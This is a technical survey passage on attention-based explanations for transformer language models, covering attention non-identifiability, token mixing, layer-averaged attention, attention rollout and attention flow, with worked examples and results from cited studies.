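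Attention weights can misrepresent which input tokens a head draws on. Heads in BERT's early layers attend mostly to preceding positions, and heads in later layers mostly to following ones. Measured at the input, however, the later heads draw on both sides about equally, because the following positions already contain information from earlier words. Many heads also attend mainly to [SEP], a marker with no content of its own that BERT places at the end of each text segment. Pascual and colleagues found that the model stores general context at [SEP], so these heads may be collecting information from the whole text.

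### Different weights can give the same output

Brunner and colleagues identified another problem within a single head. The head's output is a weighted sum of value vectors, each of which has only 64 entries in BERT. When there are more than 64 of these vectors, some must be linear combinations of others, so different attention weights can produce the same output.

If a head's value vectors have one entry each and three tokens have the values 0, 1 and 2, the weights (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) both give an output of 1. The middle token has the largest weight in the first set and the smallest in the second, but this difference cannot affect any later part of the model.

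In general, for $n$ tokens and value vectors with $d_v$ entries, there are at least

$$n - d_v - 1$$

independent directions in which a row of weights can change without affecting the output, whenever this number is positive. The 1 accounts for the requirement that the weights add up to 1. They must also stay positive, but a softmax never gives exactly zero, so there is always room for a small change. For a 512-token text in BERT, the formula gives at least 447 such directions per row. In this sense the attention weights are not identifiable: the output does not determine them. To avoid the problem, Pascual and colleagues used only texts of up to 64 tokens.

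Brunner and colleagues proposed effective attention, which subtracts the part of the attention weights that has no effect on the head's output. It equals ordinary attention for texts of up to 64 tokens and diverges from it as texts get longer. On Wikipedia passages, a large peak of attention to [SEP] in BERT's middle layers disappeared, which suggests that it had no effect on the output. This result and the finding that [SEP] stores context can both hold, because the contributions that Pascual and colleagues calculated are shares of each head's output, however small that output is, and their texts were shorter.

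Effective weights can be negative, which makes them hard to read as shares. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a different correction, under which the weights remain a probability distribution. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) objects that the original proof largely ignored the limited size of the key vectors. That limit prevents queries and keys from producing every set of weights, so some of the alternatives could never occur. This narrows the problem, but on a long text, a difference between two weights may still not affect the output.

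### Token vectors grow alike

Attention replaces vectors with weighted averages of vectors, and repeated averaging makes things similar. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, calculated how quickly this would happen in a network of attention layers alone, without residual connections or feed-forward blocks. Let $\text{res}(X)$ be the difference between the matrix of token vectors and the closest matrix whose rows are all identical. With one head per layer,

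$$\lVert \text{res}(X^L) \rVert \;\leq\; \left(\frac{4\beta}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)^{\frac{3^L-1}{2}} \lVert \text{res}(X^0) \rVert^{\,3^L}$$

where $\beta$ limits the size of the learned matrices. If the fraction in brackets is 1 and the initial difference is 0.5, the limit is 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and less than one hundred-millionth after three. The process accelerates because the attention weights are themselves computed from the vectors. As the vectors become more alike, all positions attend in the same way, which makes the next set of vectors more alike still. The end state is called rank collapse: every position holds the same vector.

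When Dong and colleagues removed the residual connections from BERT and two similar models, the token vectors collapsed rapidly, which they did not do with the connections in place. Cirrincione (2026), in *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking*, proved that residual connections are enough to prevent the collapse for almost every input, even without feed-forward blocks. But the proof concerns exact rank, and a hundred nearly identical vectors can still have full rank. Token vectors can therefore become very similar without collapsing, and measurements on real models suggest that they do.

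Yuan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models*, measured how widely token vectors spread around their average in BERT, Electra and RoBERTa. In the base and large versions of each, the spread was much smaller in the final layer than in the others. They also compared the rows of BERT's attention matrices. Different tokens had clearly different attention weights in the early layers, but the rows converged in the later layers and clustered fully in the last. The published plots cover only the first head of each layer, and the measure of spread also falls when vectors get shorter, so the strength of the effect across all heads is uncertain.

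*ShiftRAG* (2026) reports a related trend in the decoders Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Their token vectors generally become more aligned with one another through the layers and occupy fewer effective directions, most clearly in the late layers. In the middle layers, a single massive activation could produce similar measurements by itself. That explanation is weaker near the final layer, where vector lengths become more equal again.

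### What residual connections keep in place

All of this might suggest that positions in the upper layers have little to do with their original tokens. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, found that each layer mixes far less than its attention weights imply. They split the output of an attention block into a part from other positions and a part from the position itself, which includes the residual connection, and compared the lengths of the two:

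$$r_i = \frac{\lVert \text{part from other positions} \rVert}{\lVert \text{part from other positions} \rVert + \lVert \text{part from position } i \rVert}$$

By attention weights alone, 97% of the output in BERT-base comes from other positions. When the value vectors, residual connection and layer normalisation are included, the average share from other positions is 18.8%, and in RoBERTa-base it is 16.2%. The share is lower because the vectors that pass through the residual connection are much longer than those that attention adds. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2022) cites this as part of the reason tokens remain recoverable despite heavy mixing.

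Small changes still accumulate across layers. If each of BERT-base's 12 attention blocks kept 81.2% of a vector and replaced the rest, about 8% of the original would be left at the end, close to the 10.7% that Brunner and colleagues measured. The agreement is partly luck, since the same calculation gives 81% after the first layer, where they measured 30.6%. The two methods measure context differently. Kobayashi and colleagues add up the vectors from other positions before measuring their length, so opposing contributions cancel, while Brunner and colleagues' method, Hidden Token Attribution, measures each token's influence separately and includes the feed-forward block. The share of a token's own content therefore depends on the method, but both methods show considerable mixing by the last layer.

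In decoders, attention sinks slow the mixing further. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracked how far the change spread to the vectors at other positions. It spread much further when they removed the beginning-of-sequence marker, which normally serves as the sink. In a typical prompt, almost 80% of the attention in Llama 3.1 405B goes to that marker. Heads that attend to a sink add little to the vectors, so positions in a modern decoder may keep more of their own content than the network's depth suggests. Finding out how much would require direct measurements like those for BERT.

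### Using the last layer alone

Attention weights in the last layer refer to the most heavily mixed vectors in the network, even though that layer may seem the natural choice for an explanation. It is closest to the output, and in a BERT classifier it is the only layer in which just the [CLS] row of attention weights matters. For example, suppose [CLS] gives position 5 a weight of 0.6 in the last layer, and about a tenth of the vector there comes from word 5. Then only roughly 0.06 of the mixture comes from word 5 through that position. The other 0.54 comes from other words, and the weight does not show which ones.

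If the rows of the last layer are also nearly identical, they reveal little that is specific to any one position. Yuan and colleagues found a sign of this when they used the first layers of BERT to select the passages that justify a classification and the remaining layers to classify the text. The selected passages matched human annotations best when the selection used seven of the 12 layers. They attribute the decline beyond that point to the growing similarity of the token vectors, but each layer added to the selection also left one fewer for the classification.

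Last-layer weights also don't show what the read-out position collected in earlier layers. If [CLS] picked up the relevant information from "not" in layer 4, the residual stream carries it to later layers, and no later head has to attend to "not" again. The last layer's weight on "not" can then be close to zero even though that word determined the prediction.

Including earlier layers accounts for these transfers and adds weights that refer more directly to words, but it does not undo the mixing. Brunner and colleagues criticise methods that add up the attention to one position over several layers, because the position may hold a different mixture of tokens in each layer. Averaging over layers has the same weakness, since it treats attention to position 5 as attention to word 5 in every layer.

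## Averaging attention over layers: the calculation and the reasons for it

Layer-averaged attention is the simplest way to turn a stack of attention matrices into one score per token. It takes the row of weights at the read-out position from every head in every layer and averages these rows. If $r$ is the read-out position, the score of input token $i$ is

$$\bar{a}_i = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H} a_{r,i}^{\,l,h}$$

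An answer of several tokens has several read-out positions, so a further average over them gives one score for the whole answer. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *AttnTrace*, start from this version when they trace a language model's output back to the passages of a long prompt that caused it. For an answer of $T$ tokens, with $r_t$ as the position for answer token $t$, the score is

$$s_i = \frac{1}{L\,H\,T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H} a_{r_t,i}^{\,l,h}$$

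In the paper's formula, $r_t$ is the position of the answer token itself, although the model predicts each token at the position before it. This hardly matters for a 50-token answer, because the two choices of position share 49 of their 50 rows, but for a one-token answer they share none.

Summing the weights instead of averaging them ranks the tokens in the same order. Each row of weights sums to 1, so the averaged row does too. If the answer has more than one token, some of the weight goes to earlier answer tokens, so the scores of the prompt tokens sum to less than 1.

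### A worked example

Suppose a decoder with two layers of one head each has processed three tokens, and position 3 is the read-out position. The full matrix of layer 1 and the third row of layer 2 are

$$A^1=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0.9&0.1&0\\0.1&0.1&0.8\end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2_{3}=\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0.8&0.1\end{pmatrix}$$

The average of the two third rows is

$$\bar{a} = \begin{pmatrix}0.1&0.45&0.45\end{pmatrix}$$

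Tokens 2 and 3 tie, and token 1 comes last. In layer 1, position 2 drew 90% of its mixture from token 1, so much of what position 3 takes from position 2 in layer 2 may come from token 1. The calculation leaves this out because it never uses the second row of layer 1, which contains the 90% weight. Attention rollout multiplies the matrices, so it uses that row and gives token 1 a higher score.

Token 3 has a weight of 0.8 in the first layer and 0.1 in the second, and token 2 has the reverse, so both average 0.45. A token with a weight of 0.45 in both layers would get the same score. The score therefore does not show whether a token had a large weight in one layer or a moderate weight in both.

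Some researchers average whole attention matrices and then use the columns. *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025), which proposes a defence against hidden triggers in language models, averages over all $L \times H$ heads and sums each column to get the total attention a token receives from all positions. This measures how prominent a token is in the text as a whole, not its influence on one output. In a decoder, column totals also favour early tokens, because more positions can attend to them.

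### How common the practice is

Mylonas, Mollas and Tsoumakas (2022), in *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision*, looked at how researchers use attention to explain text classifiers. The most common method they found was to average attention over heads, then over layers, and then take the [CLS] row of the result.

Averaging over layers is less common in research on models that combine several kinds of input, such as images and text. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (Kibria, Lafond and Arslan, 2025) reviewed 55 studies published between January 2020 and early 2024. Attention was the most popular basis for explanations, and one of the most common methods used only the last layer. Many studies averaged over heads, but only a few averaged over layers, including a study of programming-code models that used all the decoder layers and one that diagnosed faults in machine bearings. Several did not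 report how they combined heads or layers, and Kibria and colleagues call this aggregation a major issue for attention-based explanations.

Recent work on large decoders often uses the plain average as a baseline for new methods. Wang and colleagues do this, and so does AT2, which learns a weight for each head.

### Summed weights as summed contributions

The main theoretical argument for averaging is that each head adds its output to the residual stream at the read-out position, so it seems reasonable to add up the attention weights as well. Whether this works depends on the vectors that the weights multiply.

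Let $u_j^{\,l,h} = v_j^{\,l,h}W_O^{\,l,h}$ be the vector that position $j$ would add through a head if it received all of that head's attention. The total that all heads add at position $r$ can then be regrouped by source position:

$$\sum_{l,h}\text{head}_r^{\,l,h} = \sum_j \Big(\sum_{l,h} a_{r,j}^{\,l,h}\,u_j^{\,l,h}\Big)$$

The expression in brackets is the direct contribution of position $j$. Its effect on the logit of one output word is its dot product with that word's column of the unembedding matrix. Write $g_j^{\,l,h}$ for the dot product of $u_j^{\,l,h}$ with the same column, and treat the final normalisation as fixed. The direct contribution to the logit is then

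$$c_j = \sum_{l,h} a_{r,j}^{\,l,h}\, g_j^{\,l,h} = LH\left(\bar{a}_j\,\bar{g}_j + \text{cov}_j(a,g)\right)$$

where $\bar{g}_j$ is the mean of $g_j$ over all heads and layers, and the covariance measures whether position $j$ gets more attention in the heads where its vector has more effect. If $g$ has the same positive value everywhere, the covariance is zero and $c_j$ is exactly proportional to $\bar{a}_j$. For a correct ranking it is enough that $\bar{g}_j$ is positive and equal for all tokens and that the covariance is zero.

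Small departures from this condition can change the result a lot. In the worked example, let $g$ be 1 everywhere except for token 3 in layer 1, where it is 0.2. The direct contributions are then 0.2, 0.9 and 0.26, so token 2 contributes more than three times as much as token 3 instead of tying with it. Attention sinks violate the condition because large weights on small value vectors make their covariance negative. Tokens that lower the word's logit also violate it, since attention weights are never negative.

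Lopardo and colleagues proved a related result for their one-layer classifier when they compared attention with two standard attribution methods. Gradient times input multiplies a token's embedding by the output's sensitivity to that embedding. LIME repeatedly hides random sets of words and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs. Although the two methods work very differently, their formulas have the same leading term, the attention weight times the value vector times the output weights. This term is the direct contribution $c_j$ for a single layer. It is zero if the output weights cancel the token's value vector, however much attention the token gets.

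The gradient formula has a second term because changing a token also changes the attention weights. This term is zero if the token's value vector equals the attention-weighted average of all the value vectors. Attention weights alone are therefore most informative about tokens whose value vectors are close to that average.

Lopardo and colleagues also trained a classifier with six layers of six heads on film reviews. For one negative review, the mean attention in the first layer had a correlation of −0.42 with the LIME scores, but 0.67 when they ignored the signs of the LIME scores. The attention weights roughly indicated how much each word mattered, but not whether it pushed the classifier towards a positive or negative verdict. This result covers only one review and one layer, so it illustrates the problem with signs but does not test the layer average.

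### Does total attention follow influence?

Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026) tested the additive argument on the decoder Qwen2.5-0.5B in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*. They summed the attention that each token received over all heads and layers, averaged it over all positions in the document, and compared the result with the model's Jacobian, the set of derivatives that measure how strongly each logit responds to a small change in each input embedding. The Jacobian covers every route through the model, including the feed-forward blocks and the indirect paths that direct contributions leave out.

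Over 85 documents, the rank correlation between total attention and influence was 0.53 when all heads counted equally. It rose to 0.64 when Maiorca and colleagues multiplied each weight by the length of the vector $u$. They had first removed the effect of token position, so the correlation is not just due to the extra attention that early tokens receive. When they compared the attention for one document with the influence for another, the correlation was close to zero.

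A plain sum of attention weights therefore contains some information about influence, but not much. A rank correlation of 0.53 accounts for just over a quarter of the variation in the ranks, and adding the vector lengths raises this to about 40%. The test also measured a token's influence on all the predictions in a document. An explanation of one output uses a single row per head instead of an average over many rows, so it may well be noisier.

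Even when the vectors have equal length, adding up weights is accurate only if the vectors point in similar directions. Maiorca and colleagues found that the contributions of different heads don't reinforce each other or cancel out much. Throughout the training of Pythia-410M, the size of their sum stayed within 5% of what it would be if the contributions were at right angles to each other. In four fully trained models, it was at most 17% below that value.

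Perpendicular contributions combine like the sides of a right triangle, so their combined length is less than the sum of their lengths. Suppose one token gets a weight of 0.8 from a single head, while another gets 0.2 from each of four heads. Both have a total weight of 0.8, so their averages are equal. If all the vectors have length 1 and are at right angles, the first token's contribution has length 0.8 and the second's has length 0.4. The average therefore overrates tokens that many heads attend to weakly, at least when the length of a contribution matters.

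### No layer is best for every text

The second, practical argument for averaging is that the best layer is hard to know in advance and can differ from one text to the next. Mylonas and colleagues (2022) provide the most direct evidence, using BERT and DistilBERT, a smaller model with six layers.

They fine-tuned both models on seven datasets: two of hate speech, two of biomedical texts (notes on brain scans and abstracts about cancer), one of film reviews, one of short texts labelled for style and emotion, and one of sentence pairs in which one sentence either follows from the other or contradicts it (e-SNLI). For each prediction, they combined attention across heads and across layers, in each case by taking the mean, multiplying the matrices or selecting a single one. They then reduced the final matrix to one score per token in one of four ways, such as taking the [CLS] row or averaging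 the columns. For BERT, with 12 heads and 12 layers, this makes $14 \times 14 \times 4 = 784$ combinations.

To compare them, Mylonas and colleagues introduced a measure of faithfulness called Ranked Faithful Truthfulness (RFT). It replaces one token at a time with [UNK], BERT's marker for an unknown word, and records how the predicted probability of the label changes. They preferred replacement to deletion because deletion shifts the other tokens and disturbs the attention among them. In one example, the attention weight from "metric" to "amazing" rose from 0.07 to 0.12 when they deleted "is", but only to 0.08 when they replaced it.

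Let $p$ be the original probability and $p_{-i}$ the probability after token $i$ is replaced. Then

$$\text{RFT} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{v_i}{\text{rank}_i}, \qquad v_i = \begin{cases} p - p_{-i} & \text{if the token's score is positive}\\ p_{-i} - p & \text{if it is negative}\\ -|p - p_{-i}| & \text{if it is zero}\end{cases}$$

The token with the largest absolute score has rank 1. Tokens near the top of the ranking therefore count for more, and an explanation does well if replacing its top tokens changes the prediction more than replacing other tokens does.

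Suppose that replacing three tokens lowers the probability by 0.05, 0.4 and 0.1. Ranking them in the correct order (second, third, first) gives an RFT of $(0.4 + 0.1/2 + 0.05/3)/3 \approx 0.16$, while the reverse order gives 0.08. Attention scores are never negative, so a token that works against the label always lowers their RFT, whereas a method with signed scores can get credit for identifying it.

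The table gives the RFT for BERT on single tokens. It compares the usual attention average (over heads and layers, read from [CLS]) with LIME and with Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from an empty input to the real one. The last column gives the highest RFT that any of the attention combinations reaches, chosen separately for each text.

| Dataset | LIME | Integrated Gradients | Layer average | Best combination per text |
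|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain (hate speech) | 0.180 | 0.487 | 0.455 | 0.528 |
| Ethos (hate speech) | 0.483 | 0.515 | 0.422 | 0.543 |
| Brain-scan notes | 0.068 | 0.079 | 0.063 | 0.110 |
| Cancer abstracts | 0.114 | 0.307 | 0.239 | 0.349 |
| Film reviews | 0.011 | 0.062 | 0.132 | 0.242 |
| Hummingbird (style) | 0.356 | 0.151 | 0.226 | 0.408 |
| e-SNLI (sentence pairs) | 0.292 | 0.277 | 0.246 | 0.636 |

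Mylonas and colleagues also scored whole sentences on the three datasets with longer texts. This gave ten comparisons, each ranking ten methods. For BERT, the layer average had a mean rank of 7.7 (lower is better), against 7.9 for LIME and 6.7 for Integrated Gradients. For DistilBERT, the ranks were 7.4, 7.9 and 6.8. Integrated Gradients beat the layer average in seven of the ten comparisons for each model. The layer average was therefore about as good as LIME and somewhat worse than Integrated Gradients, even though the measure disadvantages unsigned scores.

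They tried leaving out the softmax so that attention scores could be negative as well as positive. This made the layer average the worst method in nearly every comparison, because many of the resulting explanations consisted entirely of negative scores.

The large advantage in the last column is partly built in, because RFT was used both to select the combinations and to score them. The variant that chooses one combination for a whole dataset gives a fairer comparison. It beat the untuned layer average in all ten comparisons for BERT, usually by a small amount. On the cancer abstracts, for example, RFT rose only from 0.239 to 0.240. The one large gain was on e-SNLI, where RFT rose from 0.246 to 0.453.

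### What the 36% means

Mylonas and colleagues also counted how often each operation produced the best explanation of a text. Among the ways of combining layers, the mean was best in 36% of cases. Multiplication was best in only 2% of cases for BERT and 5% for DistilBERT. Among single layers, the first was most often best for BERT, at 10%, and the last for DistilBERT, at 13%. The other layers were best about equally often.

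The average was therefore the best single choice by a wide margin. If all 14 options for BERT were equally good, each would give the best explanation about 7% of the time. Some single layer did better than the average in about 60% of cases, but a user would have had to know which of the 12 layers in BERT, or the six in DistilBERT, to pick. Always using the layer that was best most often would have given the best explanation far less often than always using the average.

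These percentages measure plausibility rather than faithfulness, because the explanation counted as best was the one that agreed most closely with the passages human annotators had marked. Mylonas and colleagues found that a method's average RFT correlated with its agreement with annotators (0.73 for BERT and 0.84 for DistilBERT), so the same operations would probably do fairly well on both. But the correlation was only 0.51 for BERT on film reviews, and a model can rely on words that no annotator would mark.

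The poor result for multiplication isn't conclusive evidence against attention rollout either. Mylonas and colleagues describe the operation as multiplying the layers' matrices, and don't mention the identity matrix that rollout adds to represent the residual stream. Without it, a product of 12 matrices treats every layer as if it replaced each token's vector completely.

### When averaging cancels noise

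Averaging repeated measurements usually reduces random error, and averaging attention over layers may do the same. Unlike repeated measurements, though, some layers may contain no signal, and including them in the average dilutes the signal from the others.

A simple model shows when the benefit outweighs the dilution. Suppose that $k$ of the $L$ layers give a relevant token an extra weight $s$ and that the others give it nothing extra. Every layer also has random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, independent of the noise in other layers. A single informative layer has a signal-to-noise ratio of $s/\sigma$. In the average, the signal falls to $ks/L$ and the noise to $\sigma/\sqrt{L}$, so the ratio is

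$$\frac{ks/L}{\sigma/\sqrt{L}} = \frac{k}{\sqrt{L}}\cdot\frac{s}{\sigma}$$

If $k$ of the $L$ layers carry the signal, averaging over all layers is better than using one layer known to be informative only when $k > \sqrt{L}$. With 32 layers, at least six must carry the signal, since $\sqrt{32} \approx 5.7$. Averaging is safer than picking a layer at random, because a random layer will often carry no signal.

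Noise in different layers is unlikely to be independent, because neighbouring layers process similar vectors. If the noise in any two layers has a correlation $\rho$, the condition becomes

$$k > \sqrt{L\,\big(1 + (L-1)\rho\big)}$$

Even a correlation of 0.1 makes a large difference, especially in deep models:

| Model | Layers | Informative layers needed, independent noise | Informative layers needed, correlation of 0.1 |
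|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 12 | 4 (33%) | 6 (50%) |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 6 (19%) | 12 (38%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 9 (11%) | 27 (34%) |
| Llama 3 405B | 126 | 12 (10%) | 42 (33%) |

With independent noise, the required share of layers keeps falling as models get deeper. If the noise has a correlation of 0.1 between layers, the share never falls below about 32%, the square root of 0.1. If the noise were identical in every layer, averaging would have no benefit.

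Averaging doesn't cancel an error that all layers share. Attention sinks are the clearest case, since most of the middle layers in a decoder give most of their weight to the same token. Suppose that 21 of 32 layers give the first token a weight of 0.8 and the other 11 give it 0.1. Its average is then 0.56, more than all the other tokens combined. Researchers can leave this token out without changing the order of the others. But the 21 layers each have only 0.2 to distribute among the remaining tokens, while the other 11 each have 0.9, so about 70% of the remaining weight comes from those 11. An average that weights all layers equally can thus depend mainly on a third of them. This may even help, if heads attend to a sink when their output would not be useful.

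Noise also affects the scores of whole passages. Wang and colleagues found that attention within a passage tends to concentrate on a few tokens, such as full stops, and that the weights on the remaining tokens are weak evidence of whether the passage mattered. Averaging over all the tokens dilutes the score, so their method uses only those with the most attention.

They also describe a problem that no average over layers can solve. When several passages could each produce the same output, the attention is split among them, so each can look unimportant. If $m$ tokens have identical keys, a head must give them equal weights, so none can get more than $1/m$. In an experiment with up to ten planted passages that all supported the same false answer, the largest weight on any of their tokens fell as the number of passages grew, even though the total length of the prompt stayed the same.

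### Does averaging blur the signal?

In their widely used paper *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, Chefer, Gur and Wolf reject simple averaging of attention over layers. They argue that it blurs the signal and ignores the different roles of layers, since deeper layers are more semantic and tokens gather more context at each layer.

The first objection is partly right. Averaging lowers peaks, as when two weights of 0.8 in the worked example became 0.45. But a ranking of tokens depends only on the order of their weights. Blurring harms the ranking when the layers without a signal give the wrong tokens a larger advantage in weight than the informative layers give the right ones. With independent noise, this becomes a serious risk when fewer than about $\sqrt{L}$ layers carry the signal for a given output.

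Chefer and colleagues argue that averaging attention over layers blurs the signal, but they did not test a plain average. Their experiments included attention rollout, the attention of the last layer, and several methods based on gradients or on passing relevance backwards through the network.

One of their experiments does support the second objection. Their method weights each layer's attention by gradients and relevance scores, then combines the layers. When they used it to outline objects in images, it classified 79.7% of pixels correctly. The figure was 78.3% with only the layer nearest the output and 60.3% with only a layer near the input. The layers were not equally useful, so equal weights would have given some of them too much influence. The test used an image model and corrected attention, so it does not show how much worse a plain average would do on text.

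The point about accumulated context stands, because averaging does nothing about the mixing of tokens in later layers.

### A cheap method with no settings

Averaging is also popular because it costs almost nothing. The model computes the attention weights anyway in order to make its prediction. Mylonas and colleagues timed the methods on BERT:

| Method | Short hate-speech posts | Film reviews |
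|---|---|---|
| Layer average | 0.00004 seconds | 0.009 seconds |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.39 seconds | 3.5 seconds |
| LIME | 38 seconds | 27 seconds |
| Best combination per text | 3.1 seconds | 132 seconds |

The times for LIME depend on how many altered copies of each text it uses, which was 2,000 for the posts and 200 for the reviews. The times for averaging evidently leave out the model's own calculation, since they cover only the step from weights to scores.

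For long prompts, storing the attention weights takes little memory only if the software keeps just the rows it needs. With a prompt of 10,000 tokens, the 1,024 attention matrices of Llama 3 8B have about 100 billion entries, which take up roughly 200 gigabytes at two bytes each. The rows for one read-out position have about 10 million entries and take up 20 megabytes. Many fast implementations of attention never store the full matrices, so a user may have to calculate these rows separately.

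Averaging needs no training data and has no parameters to tune. Among the attribution methods that Wang and colleagues compared, it was the only one they listed as having no hyperparameters. This makes results easier to reproduce and avoids the risk of choosing a layer because its explanations look convincing. Users still have to decide which row to read and whether to leave out special tokens, and these decisions can change the ranking as much as the choice of layers does.

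### Models with few attention matrices or none

The formula assumes every layer has a full attention matrix. In a hybrid model such as Qwen3.5-0.8B, the sum covers only the 6 full-attention layers, so $L$ must be 6 and the result describes a quarter of the model's layers.

Layers that attend only to a local window give zero weight to every token outside it, so including them in the average lowers the scores of distant tokens whether or not those tokens mattered. If half the layers have a short window, a distant token can get an average of at most 0.5, while a nearby one can reach 1. Averaging the local-window layers separately from the full-attention layers would avoid mixing a real preference for nearby words with a restriction in the architecture.

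Some models have no attention weights, and those of commercial models are usually private. Wang and colleagues suggest using an open model such as Llama 3.1 8B to trace the output of a closed one. This assumes that different models attend to the same parts of a text, and there is now some evidence that they do. Maiorca and colleagues compared total attention per token in 67 open models from many laboratories, ranging from 0.27 to 117 billion parameters. Each model's profile for a document had an average correlation of 0.87 with the consensus of the other models on that document, but only 0.02 with the consensus on a different document. Deleting punctuation and spaces raised the agreement slightly, so shared attention to full stops does not explain it.

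To explain this, they proved that two models with similar next-word predictions must have similar patterns of input influence, provided that their outputs change smoothly and depend less on words further back. Total attention roughly follows influence, so it should be similar too. In line with this, pairs of models with closer predictions agreed more on both measures. Mamba and RWKV-4 have no attention mechanism, yet the influence of each token on their outputs matched the attention consensus of the 67 models about as well as a transformer's did.

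The averaged attention of one model can therefore indicate which tokens in a text generally matter to another model that has no attention matrices. It is much weaker evidence about a single output, because the shared pattern is an average over all positions in a document. Two models that share it can still rely on different words in the text when they choose a particular answer.

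## Multiplying attention through the layers instead of averaging

Layer-averaged attention uses only the read-out position's row of weights in each layer, so it ignores what the other positions had already collected from other tokens. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed two methods that use every row of every layer to trace information back to the input tokens. Attention rollout multiplies the layers' attention matrices. Attention flow treats the weights as pipe capacities and calculates how much could flow through the pipes.

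### Attention rollout

Rollout treats an attention weight as the share of one position's content that comes from another position. If position 3 gets 80% of its content from position 2, and position 2 got 90% of its content from token 1 in the layer below, then 72% of position 3's content comes from token 1 by this route. Other routes may also lead to token 1, so token 1's total share is the sum over all routes. Multiplying the layers' attention matrices does this calculation for every route at once.

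Information can also stay where it is, because of the residual connection. Let $W^l$ be the attention matrix of layer $l$ after averaging over heads. Abnar and Zuidema simplify the layer to $x + W^l x = (W^l + I)\,x$, where the identity matrix $I$ stands for the residual connection. Halving the sum makes each row add up to 1 again:

$$A^l = \tfrac{1}{2}W^l + \tfrac{1}{2}I, \qquad R = A^L A^{L-1}\cdots A^1$$

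The score of input token $i$ is the entry of $R$ in the row of the read-out position and column $i$.

The two-layer example that illustrated averaging had these raw weights, written here as $W$:

$$W^1=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0.9&0.1&0\\0.1&0.1&0.8\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W^2_{3}=\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0.8&0.1\end{pmatrix}$$

Mixing in the identity gives

$$A^1=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0.45&0.55&0\\0.05&0.05&0.9\end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2_{3}=\begin{pmatrix}0.05&0.4&0.55\end{pmatrix}$$

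and the row of the product for position 3 is

$$R_3 = A^2_3A^1 = \begin{pmatrix}0.2575&0.2475&0.495\end{pmatrix}$$

In the layer average, (0.1, 0.45, 0.45), token 1 scored far below the other two, but in the rollout it scores higher than token 2. Most of its score, $0.4 \times 0.45 = 0.18$, comes through position 2, which attended heavily to token 1 in the first layer. The average counts all of position 3's attention to position 2 toward token 2, whereas rollout divides it between tokens 1 and 2.

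Token 3 ranks first largely because it is at the read-out position. About half of its score, 0.25, comes from the path that follows the residual connections through both layers.

### Attention flow

Attention flow uses the same matrices $A^l$ but treats each weight as the capacity of a link between two positions. A maximum-flow algorithm then finds the largest amount that could travel between the read-out position and a given input token. A single route can carry only as much as its lowest-capacity link, so its value is the minimum of its weights instead of their product. Routes that share a link must also share its capacity.

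In the example, token 1 has three routes to the read-out position, which can carry 0.05, 0.4 and 0.05, so its flow is 0.5. Token 2 gets 0.45 and token 3 gets 0.55. The tokens rank in the same order as with rollout, but their scores are closer together and no longer add up to 1. Abnar and Zuidema saw the same tendency in real models, where flow spread its scores over a set of important tokens while rollout concentrated them on fewer.

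Flow takes much longer to compute than rollout. Doubling the number of tokens multiplies the time by about 4 for rollout at one read-out position and by about 16 for flow.

Attention flow scores also depend on whether each token's flow is calculated separately. Suppose the read-out position can receive at most 0.5 from a position in the layer below, which can receive up to 0.5 from each of two tokens. Each token has a flow of 0.5 when calculated separately, but the two share a total of 0.5 when calculated together. Any split between them gives that same maximum total.

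In *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022) used an example of this kind against Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's earlier argument that attention flows are Shapley values. In game theory, a Shapley value is a player's fair share of a group's payoff. The earlier argument assumed that tokens in the same layer do not compete for capacity. Metzger and colleagues instead run a separate calculation for each token and define a group's payoff as the sum of the results. This makes the scores Shapley values, but only trivially, as they acknowledge.

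Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025), in *Generalized Attention Flow*, keep the joint calculation and add a penalty term that leaves only one solution. They prove that the resulting scores are also Shapley values. This guarantees that the flow is divided fairly, but the flow itself may not reflect what the model used, because the capacities are still attention weights or quantities derived from them.

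### The verb-number experiment

Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a task where it is fairly clear which word should matter. A model reads the part of a sentence before the verb, such as "the key to the cabinets", and predicts whether the verb will be singular or plural. The answer depends on "key", and "cabinets" is a distraction. They trained a small encoder with six layers and eight heads per layer, which predicted the verb's number from the [CLS] token and was right 96% of the time.

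For the comparison, they used blank-out, which means replacing one token at a time with an unknown-word marker and recording how much the probability of the correct answer changes. The table gives the rank correlation between these changes and the attention scores at [CLS], averaged over 2,000 sentences. The raw row uses the weights of one layer alone, and the other two rows use scores calculated by tracing the information from that layer back to the input.

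| Method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

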